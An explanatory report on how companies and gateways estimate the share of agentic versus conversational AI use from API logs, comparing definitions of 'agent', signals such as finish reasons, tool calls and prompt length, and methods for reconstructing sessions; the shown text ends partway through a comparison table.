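# Measuring the Share of Agentic and Conversational AI Use from API Traffic

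## What an API log records and what "agentic" means

People use AI language models in two broad ways. They chat with a model, typing a question, reading the answer and typing another, or they give a task to an agent, a program in which the model uses tools to do things like open files, run code and search the web, often over many steps, before it reports back. Companies that serve these models, and gateways that pass customers' traffic on to them, publish figures for how much of their traffic is conversational and how much is agentic. The agentic share is the part of AI use that a publisher labels agentic. Every such figure is based on a log of the traffic through the company's servers, and that log usually has no field that marks traffic as agentic.

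### Two short logs

An API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model and receive its output. A request is one call to the model, which takes input, returns output, and stops. Providers count and bill input and output in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which is six tokens, counting the space at the end.

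The table holds two invented logs. In one, a person asks three questions. In the other, a coding agent fixes a bug.

| Request | What happened | Input tokens | Output tokens | Why the model stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 1 | First question | 20 | 180 | Finished its answer |
| Chat 2 | Second question | 215 | 220 | Finished its answer |
| Chat 3 | Third question | 460 | 150 | Finished its answer |
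| Agent 1 | Asks to read a file | 6,000 | 60 | Tool call |
| Agent 2 | Asks to edit the file | 8,000 | 300 | Tool call |
| Agent 3 | Asks to run a test, which fails | 8,350 | 50 | Tool call |
| Agent 4 | Asks to edit the file again | 9,000 | 250 | Tool call |
| Agent 5 | Reports that it is done | 9,300 | 100 | Finished its answer |

The last column, the finish reason, records why the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the seven values the company uses for its Claude models. A completed answer gets `end_turn` and a tool call gets `tool_use`. The other values cover cases such as refusals and answers that reached a length limit.

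A tool call is model output that requests an outside action but does not perform it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model. For tools that run on the customer's side, the customer's program sends the result in its next API request and repeats this loop as long as the finish reason is `tool_use`. In the agent rows, the program reads the file and sends back its contents, the model outputs a tool call for an edit, and the loop continues until the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call.

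*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bolin calls everything from a user's message to the agent's reply one turn, which could include hundreds of tool calls. By this definition, the chat in the table has three turns in three requests, while the agent has one turn in five requests. Each is a single session, meaning all the requests in one conversation or agent task.

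The "What happened" column is included to help the reader, but analysts often don't have that information. Metadata is what a log records about a request other than its text. OpenRouter, a gateway between many customers and many model providers, documents more than forty metadata fields per request. They include the time, the model, the token counts, the finish reason, the cost and the app that sent the request, but none contains the prompt or the answer.

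### Requests without memory

The numbers in the input column rise in both logs because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Willison writes that a model starts every prompt "from the same blank slate", so the software around it has to resend the entire conversation each time. In the smallest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a greeting takes 12 input tokens and the follow-up request takes 30, because it includes the greeting and the model's reply as well as the new question.

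Resending the history makes an agent's input grow quickly. If each step adds about *k* tokens to the history, the *n*th request carries about *nk* tokens, and a task of *N* requests sends roughly *kN*²/2 in all. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically in this way. In the invented log, the agent sends the opening 6,000 tokens (instructions, tool descriptions and the task) five times, which accounts for 30,000 of its 40,650 input tokens. When a new request begins with text the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse that work through caching and usually charges much less for the cached tokens.

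An API that works like this is stateless. Each request is complete in itself, so it need not identify the conversation or task it belongs to. OpenAI lets developers attach the ID of the previous response or a conversation object with its own ID, and Anthropic has a beta feature that stores the conversation on its side. These features are optional, and some developers deliberately avoid them. When Bolin wrote, Codex did not use the previous-response link, mainly to keep its requests stateless and to support customers who want OpenAI to retain no data. OpenRouter also has a session field, which may be empty.

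A provider would therefore receive the eight rows above mixed in with millions of others, without the labels on the left. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of tool calls in the company's own traffic, states that the company has no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions. The role "user" in a request also doesn't reliably show that a person wrote the message, because Anthropic's API uses the same role for messages that return the result of a customer-run tool.

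### Three working definitions

Even an analyst who could see everything, including the text, would have to decide what counts as agentic. Willison asked people on Twitter to define "agent", collected 211 answers, and had a language model sort them into 13 groups. Three definitions matter most here because each leads to a different way of counting.

Anthropic defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code or messaging other agents. This definition makes measurement easier because an analyst can treat a single tool call as agent behaviour and study it without knowing what came before or after. A count of tool calls doesn't quite match the definition, though, because a chatbot that never uses its search tool is still "equipped" but won't appear in the sample.

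Many programmers have settled on the definition in Willison (2025), *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the loop, tool results go back to the model, which then decides how to continue. The goal provides a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user must set the goal but decided against it, because in some systems one model sets the goal for another. Anthropic calls its own definition compatible with this one, which is fair conceptually. The two definitions can still produce quite different counts, because a loop spans several requests and is hard to detect for an analyst who cannot link them.

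OpenAI's researchers used a simpler method in their study of Codex use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) count all ChatGPT use as conversational and all Codex use as agentic. This requires no classifier or inspection of requests, and it is easy to repeat each month. Its drawback is that the two products don't divide neatly by tool use. According to a footnote, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026, so about four in ten "agentic" turns used none. ChatGPT is also far more widely used, so its tool-using turns may well outnumber those of Codex. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not absolute, but they also warn against replacing it with tool use, because some simple conversations include tool calls and some agentic work uses few tools.

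Labeling traffic by product also requires the publisher to know which product sent it. OpenAI knows this for traffic from its own apps, but a company that sells API access to thousands of other firms may know only which account it bills.

### Tools, steps and independence

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that "agentic" combines three properties: using tools, taking many steps, and acting without human direction. These often occur together in a coding agent, but they don't have to.

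*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency, which concerns changing an environment through tools, from autonomy, the extent to which a designer intends an agent to run without user involvement. A program that runs calculations in the background without supervision can have more autonomy than an agent with more power to act. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. On that view, a yes-or-no label omits most of what an overseer would want to know.

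The number of steps can also mislead, because a script can call a model 500 times in a fixed order without making any decisions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running. This definition excludes the script but includes a coding agent that makes only five calls, if the model chose them in response to a failed test.

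Independence from people is the hardest of these to detect in a log. A tool call appears in the record of a single request, and a series of steps appears across several, but human direction often happens elsewhere, on the user's screen or in a later review. Anthropic treats autonomy as something that emerges from a deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user's supervision, and it cautions that an agent that looks autonomous from the API may have human review downstream. Standard tests of autonomy don't fill the gap. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most of them rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs and give little indication of how much its users delegate to it.

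Many people, however, use "agentic" to mean working independently. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI press pack from October 2025 that defines an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", with no mention of tools. OpenAI has therefore defined agents by independence in public and by product in its research.

### Four test cases

Four ordinary uses show where the definitions part company.

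| Case | Equipped with tools | Tools in a loop | Agentic product | Runs without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that makes one web search | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
| Nightly job that summarises 10,000 documents | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coding agent whose every action a person approves | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long roleplay chat | Usually no | No | No | No |

The chatbot is an agent under Anthropic's definition, since it has a tool and uses it. A programmer may count a single search as a loop, though hardly anyone else would, and the log doesn't settle the question. When the provider runs the search on its own servers, the whole exchange can fit inside one request. In the example in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, and the response ends with `end_turn`, just as an answer from memory would. The clearest trace of the search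 in the metadata is a counter of 1 in the usage record. If the customer's own software had run the search, the same question would have taken two requests, and the first would have ended with `tool_use`.

The nightly job sends 10,000 requests, and no person is involved until somebody reads the summaries in the morning. It does not need tools, and Anthropic lists summarisation among the tasks for which they are a poor fit. A script fixes the order and number of the calls, so the job also fails the test in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* and is automated but not agentic. An analyst who sorts traffic by whether a person is typing will still count it as agentic, and OpenAI's press-pack wording would arguably include it too. The job fits neither of the categories that published shares usually offer, agentic and conversational, which is a reason to add a third.

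A coding agent whose user approves each action counts as agentic under every definition based on tools or products, but not under one based on independence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires this approval by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure passed 40% by the 750th session. A strict test of independence would exclude much of the use of a product commonly called an agent. It would also be hard to apply, because approval happens between two requests, and the tool call and its result look the same whether a person approved the action or the software went ahead alone.

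A roleplay chat can run to hundreds of requests with a growing history, so its token counts resemble those of a long coding task. It is not agentic, though, because a person steers every exchange and nothing happens outside the text. If the app gives the model tools to save notes about the story, the chat counts as agentic under Anthropic's definition, even though few users would notice any difference. Willison considers an extra set of tools the most promising way to give a model long-term memory.

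The "tools in a loop" definition comes closest of the three to capturing what sets an agent apart, provided that the model chooses the steps. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires linked requests. A stateless log can show tool calls, and a company has product names readily available. Much of the published evidence uses these two proxies instead.

### The share as a fraction

An agentic share is a fraction:

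agentic share = (units labelled agentic) ÷ (all units in the same body of traffic)

To fill it in, a publisher has to choose a label, a unit and a body of traffic. The two invented logs show how much these choices matter. If they were all the traffic, and everything in the coding task were labeled agentic, the agentic share would be 50% by session or by user (one of two), 62.5% by request (five of eight) and 58% by output tokens. By input and output tokens together it would be 97%, mostly because the agent sends its long history repeatedly.

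The share also depends on the label and on which traffic is counted. If requests are still the unit but only those ending in a tool call are labeled agentic, the agent's closing message counts as conversational and the share falls from 62.5% to 50%. With the original label, the share can change if the person was chatting in the provider's own app and the provider reports only on requests that outside software sends through its API. The chat is then left out of the denominator, and the agentic share is 100% in any unit, even though the person and the agent behaved the same way.

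## Signs in a single request: tool calls, prompt length and model type

A company that cannot link requests can still judge each one by the model that handled it, its token counts and its finish reason. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), did this for more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. They concluded that agentic use had become the new default.

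The study used metadata from billions of requests, without access to prompts or answers. The records go back about two years, but most of the analysis covers the thirteen months to the end of November 2025. Unless otherwise noted, the charts show weekly totals of input and output tokens. The study cites four trends as evidence of a shift to agents.

| Sign | What the team measured | Earlier | Late 2025 |
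|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | Share of all tokens handled by reasoning models | Negligible (early 2025) | Over 50% |
| Tool calls | Share of all tokens in requests that finish with a tool call | Low | Higher |
| Prompt length | Average input tokens per request | About 1,500 (early 2024) | Over 6,000 |
| Topic | Share of all tokens spent on programming | About 11% (early 2025) | Over 50% |

The paper describes a steady rise in tool calls, apart from a spike in May 2025 that came largely from one account, but gives no percentage for the rise in its text. Agents probably explain a good part of all four trends. But each measure can also rise for other reasons, and the paper calls its results "indicative behavioral patterns rather than definitive measurements".

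### Model type, topic and length

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The study's reasoning share counts every token such a model handles, including the prompt, so a person who asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for a soup recipe adds to it. When AI companies replace older models with reasoning models, the share rises as people switch, even if they chat exactly as before. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute part of the growth to the release of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

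The measure also misses agents that run on non-reasoning models. In early 2025, when reasoning models handled almost none of the traffic, a few models already accounted for most tokens in requests with tools. One of them was GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model.

The programming figures come from the text of prompts rather than from ordinary metadata. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and gave the research team only the labels. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which is roughly 250 tokens, or about 1% of a 20,000-token coding request. Agent requests usually open with standing instructions, so if those 1,000 characters include them, the label may describe the app better than the task.

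The starting point of the trend is also unclear. The paper gives 11% for early 2025, but it also notes that consistent labels only became available in May and recommends treating the topic results as a picture of mid-2025. Even a perfect topic label wouldn't identify agents, because a student who asks why a loop never ends is chatting about programming, while an agent that reconciles invoices isn't programming at all.

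Prompt length is a more plausible sign of agentic use, because agents resend a growing history with every request. But long chats do this too, and a person can paste in a whole contract and ask one question about it. One study attributes the growth in prompt length mainly to programming, where requests "routinely exceed 20K input tokens", while prompts on other topics changed little in length.

The length figures also conflict. The study puts the average prompt at over 6,000 tokens, but the average prompt and answer together at just over 5,400. Both averages can't be true of the same requests. The two charts may cover different periods, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

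Prompts in logs from real coding agents are much longer than either figure. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) collected 357,161 model calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. At the median, a call reused about 119,000 tokens of cached history, added 875 new input tokens and produced 214 tokens of output. A high threshold for prompt length would catch most of these calls, but it would miss the bug-fixing agent in the invented log, whose prompts never passed 9,300 tokens, and it would also catch a long enough roleplay chat.

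### Tools offered, tools called, and requests that finish with a tool call

Tool use is a more direct sign of an agent than any of these, but people use the phrase for three different measurements. A customer offers a tool by describing it in the request. The model calls the tool by writing a tool call in its output. The request finishes with a tool call if the model then stops until the customer's software returns a result.

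OpenRouter began recording whether a request offered tools only in September 2025, in a field called Input Tool, so Aubakirova and colleagues used the finish reason instead. They don't fully distinguish offering tools from calling them, though. One chart's caption describes the leading models by volume of tools "provided", while the text discusses the same chart as tool "invocation".

SaaStr, a publication for software businesses, reports all three measurements from a later talk by Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer. In one frontier model family, which the article does not name, around 55% of requests offered tools, the model used them 83% of the time, and 46% of completions finished because of a tool call. The arithmetic works:

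0.55 × 0.83 ≈ 0.46

Out of 1,000 requests, then, 550 offered tools and 450 did not. The model used a tool in about 457 of the 550 and used none in the other 93 or so. An analyst who counts requests that offer tools would report an agentic share of 55%, and one who counts responses whose finish reason is a tool call would report 46%.

Multiplying 55% by 83% gives about 46%, the third figure, so "used" and "finished" may be the same measurement here. Someone could have calculated the 83% by dividing 46 by 55, which gives 84%, a difference small enough to come from rounding. If the figures were measured separately, nearly every request in which the model used a tool also stopped to wait for a result.

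Some of the 93 requests with unused tools presumably came from chatbots that had a search tool and didn't need it. Others would have been the last requests in agents' tasks, which offer tools like the earlier ones but end with ordinary text. In the coding agent logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, nearly nine in ten model calls led to another call with tool results, and most of the rest were final answers. If all 550 requests with tools had come from agents like these, about 490 would have ended with a tool call. About 460 did, which is close enough to suggest that most of the requests with tools came from working agents rather than chatbots. The comparison is rough, since the 43 developers in the logs don't represent OpenRouter's customers.

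A finish reason also doesn't show that a tool call succeeded. The 2025 study describes its measure as counting successful tool invocations, but the finish reason is logged before the tool runs, and the call can still fail. According to SaaStr, this happens when the model invents a tool name or gets the parameters wrong. In a live demonstration, Clark sent 213 tool calls to a model at one provider and got an error. The errors disappeared when Clark switched to another provider of the same model.

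The study's measure gives an agentic share of 75% for the two invented logs. Four of the five agent requests end with a tool call, and those four contain 32,010 of the 42,655 tokens. The whole agent task contains 97% of the tokens. The difference comes from the agent's last request, which includes the full history but counts as chat because it doesn't end with a tool call.

### The claim about the median request

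Aubakirova and colleagues claim more than the four trends show when they write that "the median LLM request" is now part of an agent-like loop, "invoking external tools". For this to be true, at least half of all requests would have to belong to such loops, and the study doesn't report that share. Three of the trends are measured as shares of tokens and the fourth as an average, and neither can establish a median.

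The programming share shows why. Suppose programming accounts for half of all tokens, and a programming request is *r* times as long as any other request. Programming's share of requests, *p*, then satisfies *pr* = 1 − *p*, so

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

In the study, programming prompts are three to four times as long as general-purpose ones, so even with half of all tokens, programming makes up only 20% to 25% of requests. If all of those requests came from agents, agents in other fields would still have to make at least another quarter of all requests for the median request to come from an agent.

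Average prompt length is an equally imprecise guide to the typical request. If 900 requests have 1,000 tokens each and 100 have 51,000, the average is 6,000 and the median is 1,000. With an average of 6,000, the median could be anything up to 12,000. The average does limit the share of very long requests. Requests as long as those in *TraceLab*, at about 120,000 input tokens, could have made up no more than 5% of OpenRouter's requests, because at 5% they would account for the whole 6,000-token average. Agents with shorter histories could still have been common.

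There is little direct evidence on requests. TeamDay's *What OpenRouter's Trillion Tokens Reveal About Agent Adoption* reports that the share of calls to Anthropic's models that end with a tool request rose from under 5% to "well north of 25%" in twelve months. This is weak evidence because the article is a secondhand summary of an earlier interview with Clark. If the figures are roughly right, most requests still ended some other way, even for the company whose models accounted for the largest share of programming spending on OpenRouter.

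The team seems to have had doubts too. In the next paragraph, they write that agentic use will take over the majority of traffic "soon enough, if not already", a weaker and more defensible claim. Clark's later figures make the stronger claim plausible for one model family, because 46% of its requests finished with a tool call and some of the remaining requests with tools were probably closing messages. The team had a record of every request, so a count of requests by finish reason would have been better evidence than anything they published on this point.

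### Coding agents that end with an ordinary stop

Even that count would depend on how programmers build their agents. Requesty, another gateway, published finish reasons for four coding tools in April 2026, and they differed widely between tools.

| Coding tool | Most common finish reason | Share of calls | How the model requests an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | Tool call | 91% | Tool calls through the API, by default since December 2025 |
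| Claude Code | Tool call | 73% | Tool calls through the API |
| Cline | Ordinary stop | 81% | Tool calls through the API for some models and providers, plain text for the rest |
| Aider | Ordinary stop | 87% | File edits written as plain text |

An analyst who relied on the finish reason would label most traffic from Roo Code and Claude Code agentic and most traffic from Cline and Aider conversational, even though all four tools help programmers change code.

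Aider's documentation explains its figure. *Edit formats* describes several ways for a model to write file changes as text. In the simplest, the model returns a complete new copy of the file. In another, it writes a block with the lines to find and the lines to replace them with. Aider's own software then reads the text and changes the file. The model has requested an action, but its response appears in the API as a finished answer.

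Cline is changing how models make tool calls. Baumann (2025) explains in *Cline v3.35* that earlier versions asked models to write tool calls as XML, a tag-based text format, inside their answers. From October 31, 2025, Cline sent tool definitions to the API and received proper tool calls, but only for certain newer models and a list of providers that includes OpenRouter but not Requesty. Models without this support kept the text method. If that list was unchanged in April 2026, it would account for most of the 81%, and the same programmer doing the same job in Cline would leave mostly tool calls in OpenRouter's log and mostly ordinary stops in Requesty's.

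Roo Code made the same change more completely. Its release notes for version 3.35 list Requesty among more than fifteen providers that gained support for proper tool calls, and Roo Code (2025) made these calls the default for models that support them on December 18. It had deprecated the XML option for new tasks by the end of that month, according to its *28 Releases. 31 Days*. This fits the 91% that Requesty recorded four months later.

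A gateway's agentic share can therefore jump because its customers installed an update. Cline's change came a month before the OpenRouter study's data ended, so it may have contributed to the last part of the rise in tool calls. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it contributed.

These updates also changed how the agents worked, not just how their requests were labelled. Baumann writes that each Cline request used about 15% fewer tokens and that Cline could now read three files at once instead of one after another, which means fewer requests for the same work. Roo Code mentions an internal test in which a small Claude model's success rate rose from about 27% to about 95% after the switch, but doesn't define the test or the sample. If the effect is anywhere near that size, agents will have started finishing tasks they used to abandon, and some of the growth in tool calls after such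 an update reflects a real increase in agent activity.

Roo Code and Claude Code both use proper tool calls, so the gap between them has a different explanation. If an average turn takes *N* requests and only the last one ends with ordinary text, the share of requests that end with a tool call is (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*. A share of 91% corresponds to about eleven requests per turn, and 73% to fewer than four. Shorter tasks or more questions from users would be enough to produce the lower figure. In the *TraceLab* logs, at least a quarter of the messages that developers sent to their coding agents led to no tool call at all. Those exchanges would look like chat in a log, and some probably were.

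An analyst can correct for some of this with the app name, if the log includes it. The name "Aider", for example, is more informative about a request than the finish reason. App names are similar to the product labels that OpenAI's researchers used, and they have the same drawback, because a single product can serve both kinds of use.

### Many actions inside one request

The finish reason doesn't show Aider's actions because the model writes them as text. It also doesn't show actions that the provider carries out itself, such as the search for Claude Shannon's birth date. OpenAI also distinguishes its built-in tools, such as web search, from connections to third-party systems and from functions that run the customer's own code.

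Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes how a model can write a program, run it, read the error message, edit the file and run it again, all on Anthropic's servers and within the same request. The customer never sends back a tool result, so the log can contain just one request with an ordinary finish reason, where the coding agent in the invented log needed five requests. This is clearly an agent by the "tools in a loop" definition, but it can't be identified from the finish reason.

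Anthropic limits its server-side loop to ten rounds per request by default. A response that reaches the limit ends with the finish reason `pause_turn`, and the customer sends it back so that the model can continue. Shorter loops don't produce a `pause_turn`, so it is good evidence of many steps, perhaps better than a single `tool_use`. An analyst who counts only `tool_use` will miss this evidence.

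Counting the tools offered in a request can also miss code execution. Anthropic's current web search tool can run code to filter results before the model reads them, and the API sets this up without the customer asking for it, so the request lists a search tool but no code tool. Billing records are unreliable too. Code execution carries no extra charge when used with web search, and when a request includes files, Anthropic bills for execution time even if the model never runs code.

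A single model call can also include several tool calls. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, a model call contained 1.2 tool calls on average and four at the 99th percentile, so a count of finish reasons would miss some actions, but not many. It could miss many more with a newer technique, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and handles the results itself.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept within their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, this takes 20 round trips through the model, and each one adds expense records to the history. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes one script that makes all 20 lookups and returns only the names of employees who overspent. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature where the model writes JavaScript that can call tools in parallel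 and use loops and conditions.

The log entries depend on where the tools run. If the customer's software performs the lookups, the script pauses when it needs a result, and Anthropic's API returns a response that ends with `tool_use`. A script that checks the employees one at a time could produce 20 of these pauses, even though the model made a single decision at the start, while one that sends all the lookups together could produce one pause with 20 tool calls. A count of finish reasons would therefore be 20 or 1 for the same task, depending on how the script sends its lookups, which is unrelated to how independently the agent worked.

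Calling tools from a script also makes prompt length a weaker sign of agentic use, because intermediate results never enter the model's history. Anthropic estimates that calling ten tools directly uses roughly ten times as many tokens as calling them from a script and returning a summary. In its test of a project-management agent with 75 tools, the method cut billed input by about 38% with no loss of accuracy. Agents could therefore do the same work with much shorter prompts, and the drop in average prompt length could be mistaken for a decline in agentic use.

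Coding agents may change less than others. An agent tracking down a bug usually has to read each result before it can choose the next step, and a script saves nothing in that case. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needed only one or two tool calls in sequence, Anthropic found that the new method left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. The savings are largest for jobs like the budget check, which require many similar lookups and few decisions between them.

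Providers could recover much of the missing detail from their own records. Each tool call in an Anthropic response has a field that shows whether the model made the call directly or a script made it, and Anthropic counts each scripted call separately towards the customer's rate limit. If providers published the number of tool calls per request, including calls run on their own servers, the data would give a much better picture of tool use than the finish reason does.

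## Signs across requests: sessions, turns and self-correction loops

An analyst can identify a finish reason or a long prompt from a single request, but has to reassemble a session's requests to see the model choosing its own series of steps or changing its plan after a failed test. With a stateless API, the provider usually has to infer which requests belong to the same session, and this is harder for agents than for chats.

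### Joining requests by their text

Resending the history leaves a trail, because each new input usually begins with the old input and the model's old output. An analyst who has the text can therefore take all requests from one API key (the credential that tells the provider which account to bill) and join them as follows:

1. Sort the key's requests by time.
2. For each request B, look for an earlier request A whose input and output together form the beginning of B's input.
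3. If several requests fit, link B to the one with the longest matching text, or to the most recent one if there is a tie.
4. If none fits, treat B as the start of a new session.
5. Give the same session number to all requests that are connected by links.

In the invented logs, the second chat request has 215 input tokens. The first 200 are the opening question and its answer, and the other 15 are the new question. The agent's second request begins with 6,060 tokens from its first, followed by 1,940 new tokens, mostly the contents of the file. The method would sort the eight rows into one chat and one agent task, whatever order they arrived in.

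Where the provider may not keep text, it can keep hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and the same text always produces the same code. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, used hashes to rebuild sessions from two hours of traffic to a commercial coding-agent product. Their log held each prompt as a sequence of hashes, one for every 512 tokens. They linked a request to an earlier one from the same user if its hashes began with the earlier request's hashes and its turn number was one higher. (A "turn" in their paper is a single request, and its number comes from counting the past messages in the prompt.)

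This version compares only inputs, which avoids a problem with step 2. *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026) reports that about 40% of the tokens a reasoning model generates are reasoning that later requests typically don't reuse. When a later request leaves out that reasoning, an exact match on the whole output would fail.

Block size also matters, because hashing in large blocks can link the requests in an agent task but miss those in a short chat. With 512-token blocks, the agent's first request fills eleven blocks, while the invented chat never fills one and so leaves nothing to match.

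Cached token counts, which are metadata, show that a request began with recently processed text but not where that text came from. In the traces that Wang and colleagues studied, about 67% of the reuse came from the same session and 18% to 20% from system prompts, the standing instructions shared by every user of the same agent software.

### Time gaps and session identifiers

A time-gap rule needs only timestamps. The analyst picks a maximum pause and starts a new session whenever an API key sends no requests for longer than that. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that analysts can use to test such a rule, although its subject is server memory. It uses 17 million requests from Deep Research, a Microsoft 365 agent that answers questions through repeated searches, to simulate how often a server would have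 to reprocess a session's history if it deleted idle histories after a set time. A time-gap rule with the same limit would split a session at each deletion that forces reprocessing.

| Longest pause allowed | Requests that would start a session | Pieces per real session |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.07% | 1.0 |
| 1 hour | 4.53% | 1.1 |
| 15 minutes | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes | 6.7% | 1.6 |
| 1 minute | 14.1% | 3.5 |

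The last column divides each rate by 4.07%, the share of requests that actually opened a session. A one-hour limit looks fairly safe, but a one-minute limit is useless. No practical limit would keep every session whole, since the longest pause within a session was 7.9 days.

The simulated data also identified which requests belonged together, information a real analyst lacks. If a developer uses an ordinary key to finish three tasks before lunch, the one-hour rule counts them as one long session. A key shared by a company's whole staff may never go an hour without a request during the working day, so the rule would merge hundreds of people's work.

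The client software could show which requests belong together by sending a session identifier. Dhanani and Kosec, who work on NVIDIA's serving system Dynamo, point out that servers receive "anonymous tokenized requests" while the agent software tracks which agents have just started and which are waiting for a tool. Dynamo lets that software attach hints to a request, such as its priority and expected output length. Dhanani and Kosec also discuss adding tags that mark a subagent's requests as one session.

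Identifiers work well when they are present, but in Microsoft's own Enterprise Chat only 75.2 million of 104 million requests had a valid one, compared with nearly all Deep Research requests. Discarding requests without a valid identifier therefore biases the sample towards agents. If the two products had equal numbers of requests, the measured agentic share would be 58% instead of 50%.

An identifier also depends on how the client's programmers define a session. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers 24 hours of traffic from three deployed agents, describes sessions that users can resume after long pauses. Resuming can copy old history into a new log. In *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of six developers' work with coding agents, the researchers had to remove such duplicates before counting tool calls.

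### What breaks the links

Summarised history is probably the biggest problem for text matching. When an agent's history nears the model's input limit, the software replaces most of it with a summary, which programmers call compaction. Dhanani and Kosec give an example in which about 175,000 tokens shrink to about 40,000. The next request no longer begins with the earlier text, so the method starts a new session in the middle of the task.

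Compaction happens in few sessions, but those sessions are long. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports compaction in 7.8% of sessions in a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent. Those sessions contained 37% of the requests and 44% of the tokens. In the Claude Code and Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, 9.7% of sessions were compacted, an average of 3.7 times each, usually while the agent was in the middle of its work.

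An analyst who can read the text can repair some of these breaks, because the summary appears first in one request's output and then in the next request's input. Token counts alone are less help. Zhu and colleagues identified compaction by a drop of at least 64,000 input tokens from near the session's peak, without a quick recovery, but they already knew which session each request belonged to. On a busy key, an analyst couldn't use the same rule to tell which of a hundred shorter requests continues the task.

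Subagents break the links between requests differently. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a job, often with a fresh context (the text the model receives). *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code used at least one subagent in 48% of the sessions collected. Some subagents make only one to three requests. If the first of these doesn't repeat the lead agent's history, text matching treats them as a separate session, short enough to be mistaken for a chat. Agent software also makes auxiliary model calls, which can look like one-question chats.

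Even a small edit can break the link between two requests, particularly near the beginning of the prompt. If the software puts the current time or a new list of tools in the system prompt, the new input differs from the old one from that point on, even though the conversation has continued. Software does edit histories. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, nearly a third of the Codex requests that opened with a new user message had a shorter input than the request before. A looser rule that accepts partial matches would recover many of these links, but it would also link requests from unrelated users who share a template.

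Two requests can also continue the same earlier one. Copilot's agent sometimes sends several requests at once, and in about 63% of turns with more than one request, some of them overlapped in time. A chat user who edits an old question and resubmits it also creates a branch. The linked requests then form a tree, and the analyst has to decide whether to measure a session's depth by all its requests or only those on the longest path.

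Shared keys cause the opposite error by joining unrelated requests. A single user in Wang and colleagues' log may be one person or a whole organisation, and proxies can hide where a request came from. Two employees who pick the same opening option in the same app may send identical first requests. If the model's answers also match, the text doesn't show which employee sent the second message.

When the server stores the conversation, as with OpenAI's previous-response link, the customer sends the new message and an ID instead of the full history. An analyst who can read the ID can link the requests exactly, but a program that only compares inputs will count every message as a new session.

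Finally, an agent may use several models. Deep Research uses several within a single session, and 6.4% of Copilot sessions changed models. If the models belong to different companies, each company has only part of the session.

These breaks affect agent sessions most, and their effect on a published share depends on how the analyst labels sessions. Suppose there are 100 chats and 10 agent tasks of 40 requests each, so agents account for 9% of sessions. If every agent task breaks into five equal pieces and the analyst recognises each piece as agentic, the share rises to 33% (50 of 150). If the analyst labels only sessions of ten or more requests as agentic, the share falls to zero, because each piece has eight.

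### How well reconstruction works in practice

Anthropic could examine the text around each tool call but could not reliably link requests to its public API into sessions. The company attributes this to its limited view of how customers build their agents.

Anthropic's sample of 998,481 separate tool calls overrepresents long coding tasks, because an agent that makes 200 tool calls has 200 times as many chances to enter the sample as one that makes a single call. In Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish.

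Wang and colleagues linked their requests into sessions, but their traffic came from a single coding product, and it is unclear how complete the reconstructed sessions are. The sessions averaged 2.3 requests, compared with an average of 33 in an open collection of Codex runs on benchmark tasks and a median of 15 in Copilot. Benchmark tasks are probably harder than most daily work, and a two-hour log cuts off any session that began earlier or ended later. Still, 2.3 is so low for a coding agent that the reconstruction probably missed some links between requests. It also treats subagents as separate sessions, which would lower the average too.

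### Counting requests per session and per turn

Companies that run both the product and the servers don't have to guess, so their traces give the best comparison of chat and agents.

| Traffic | Median requests per session | Mean requests per turn | Requests without a new user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Enterprise Chat (Arya and colleagues) | 3 | 2.5 | 60% |
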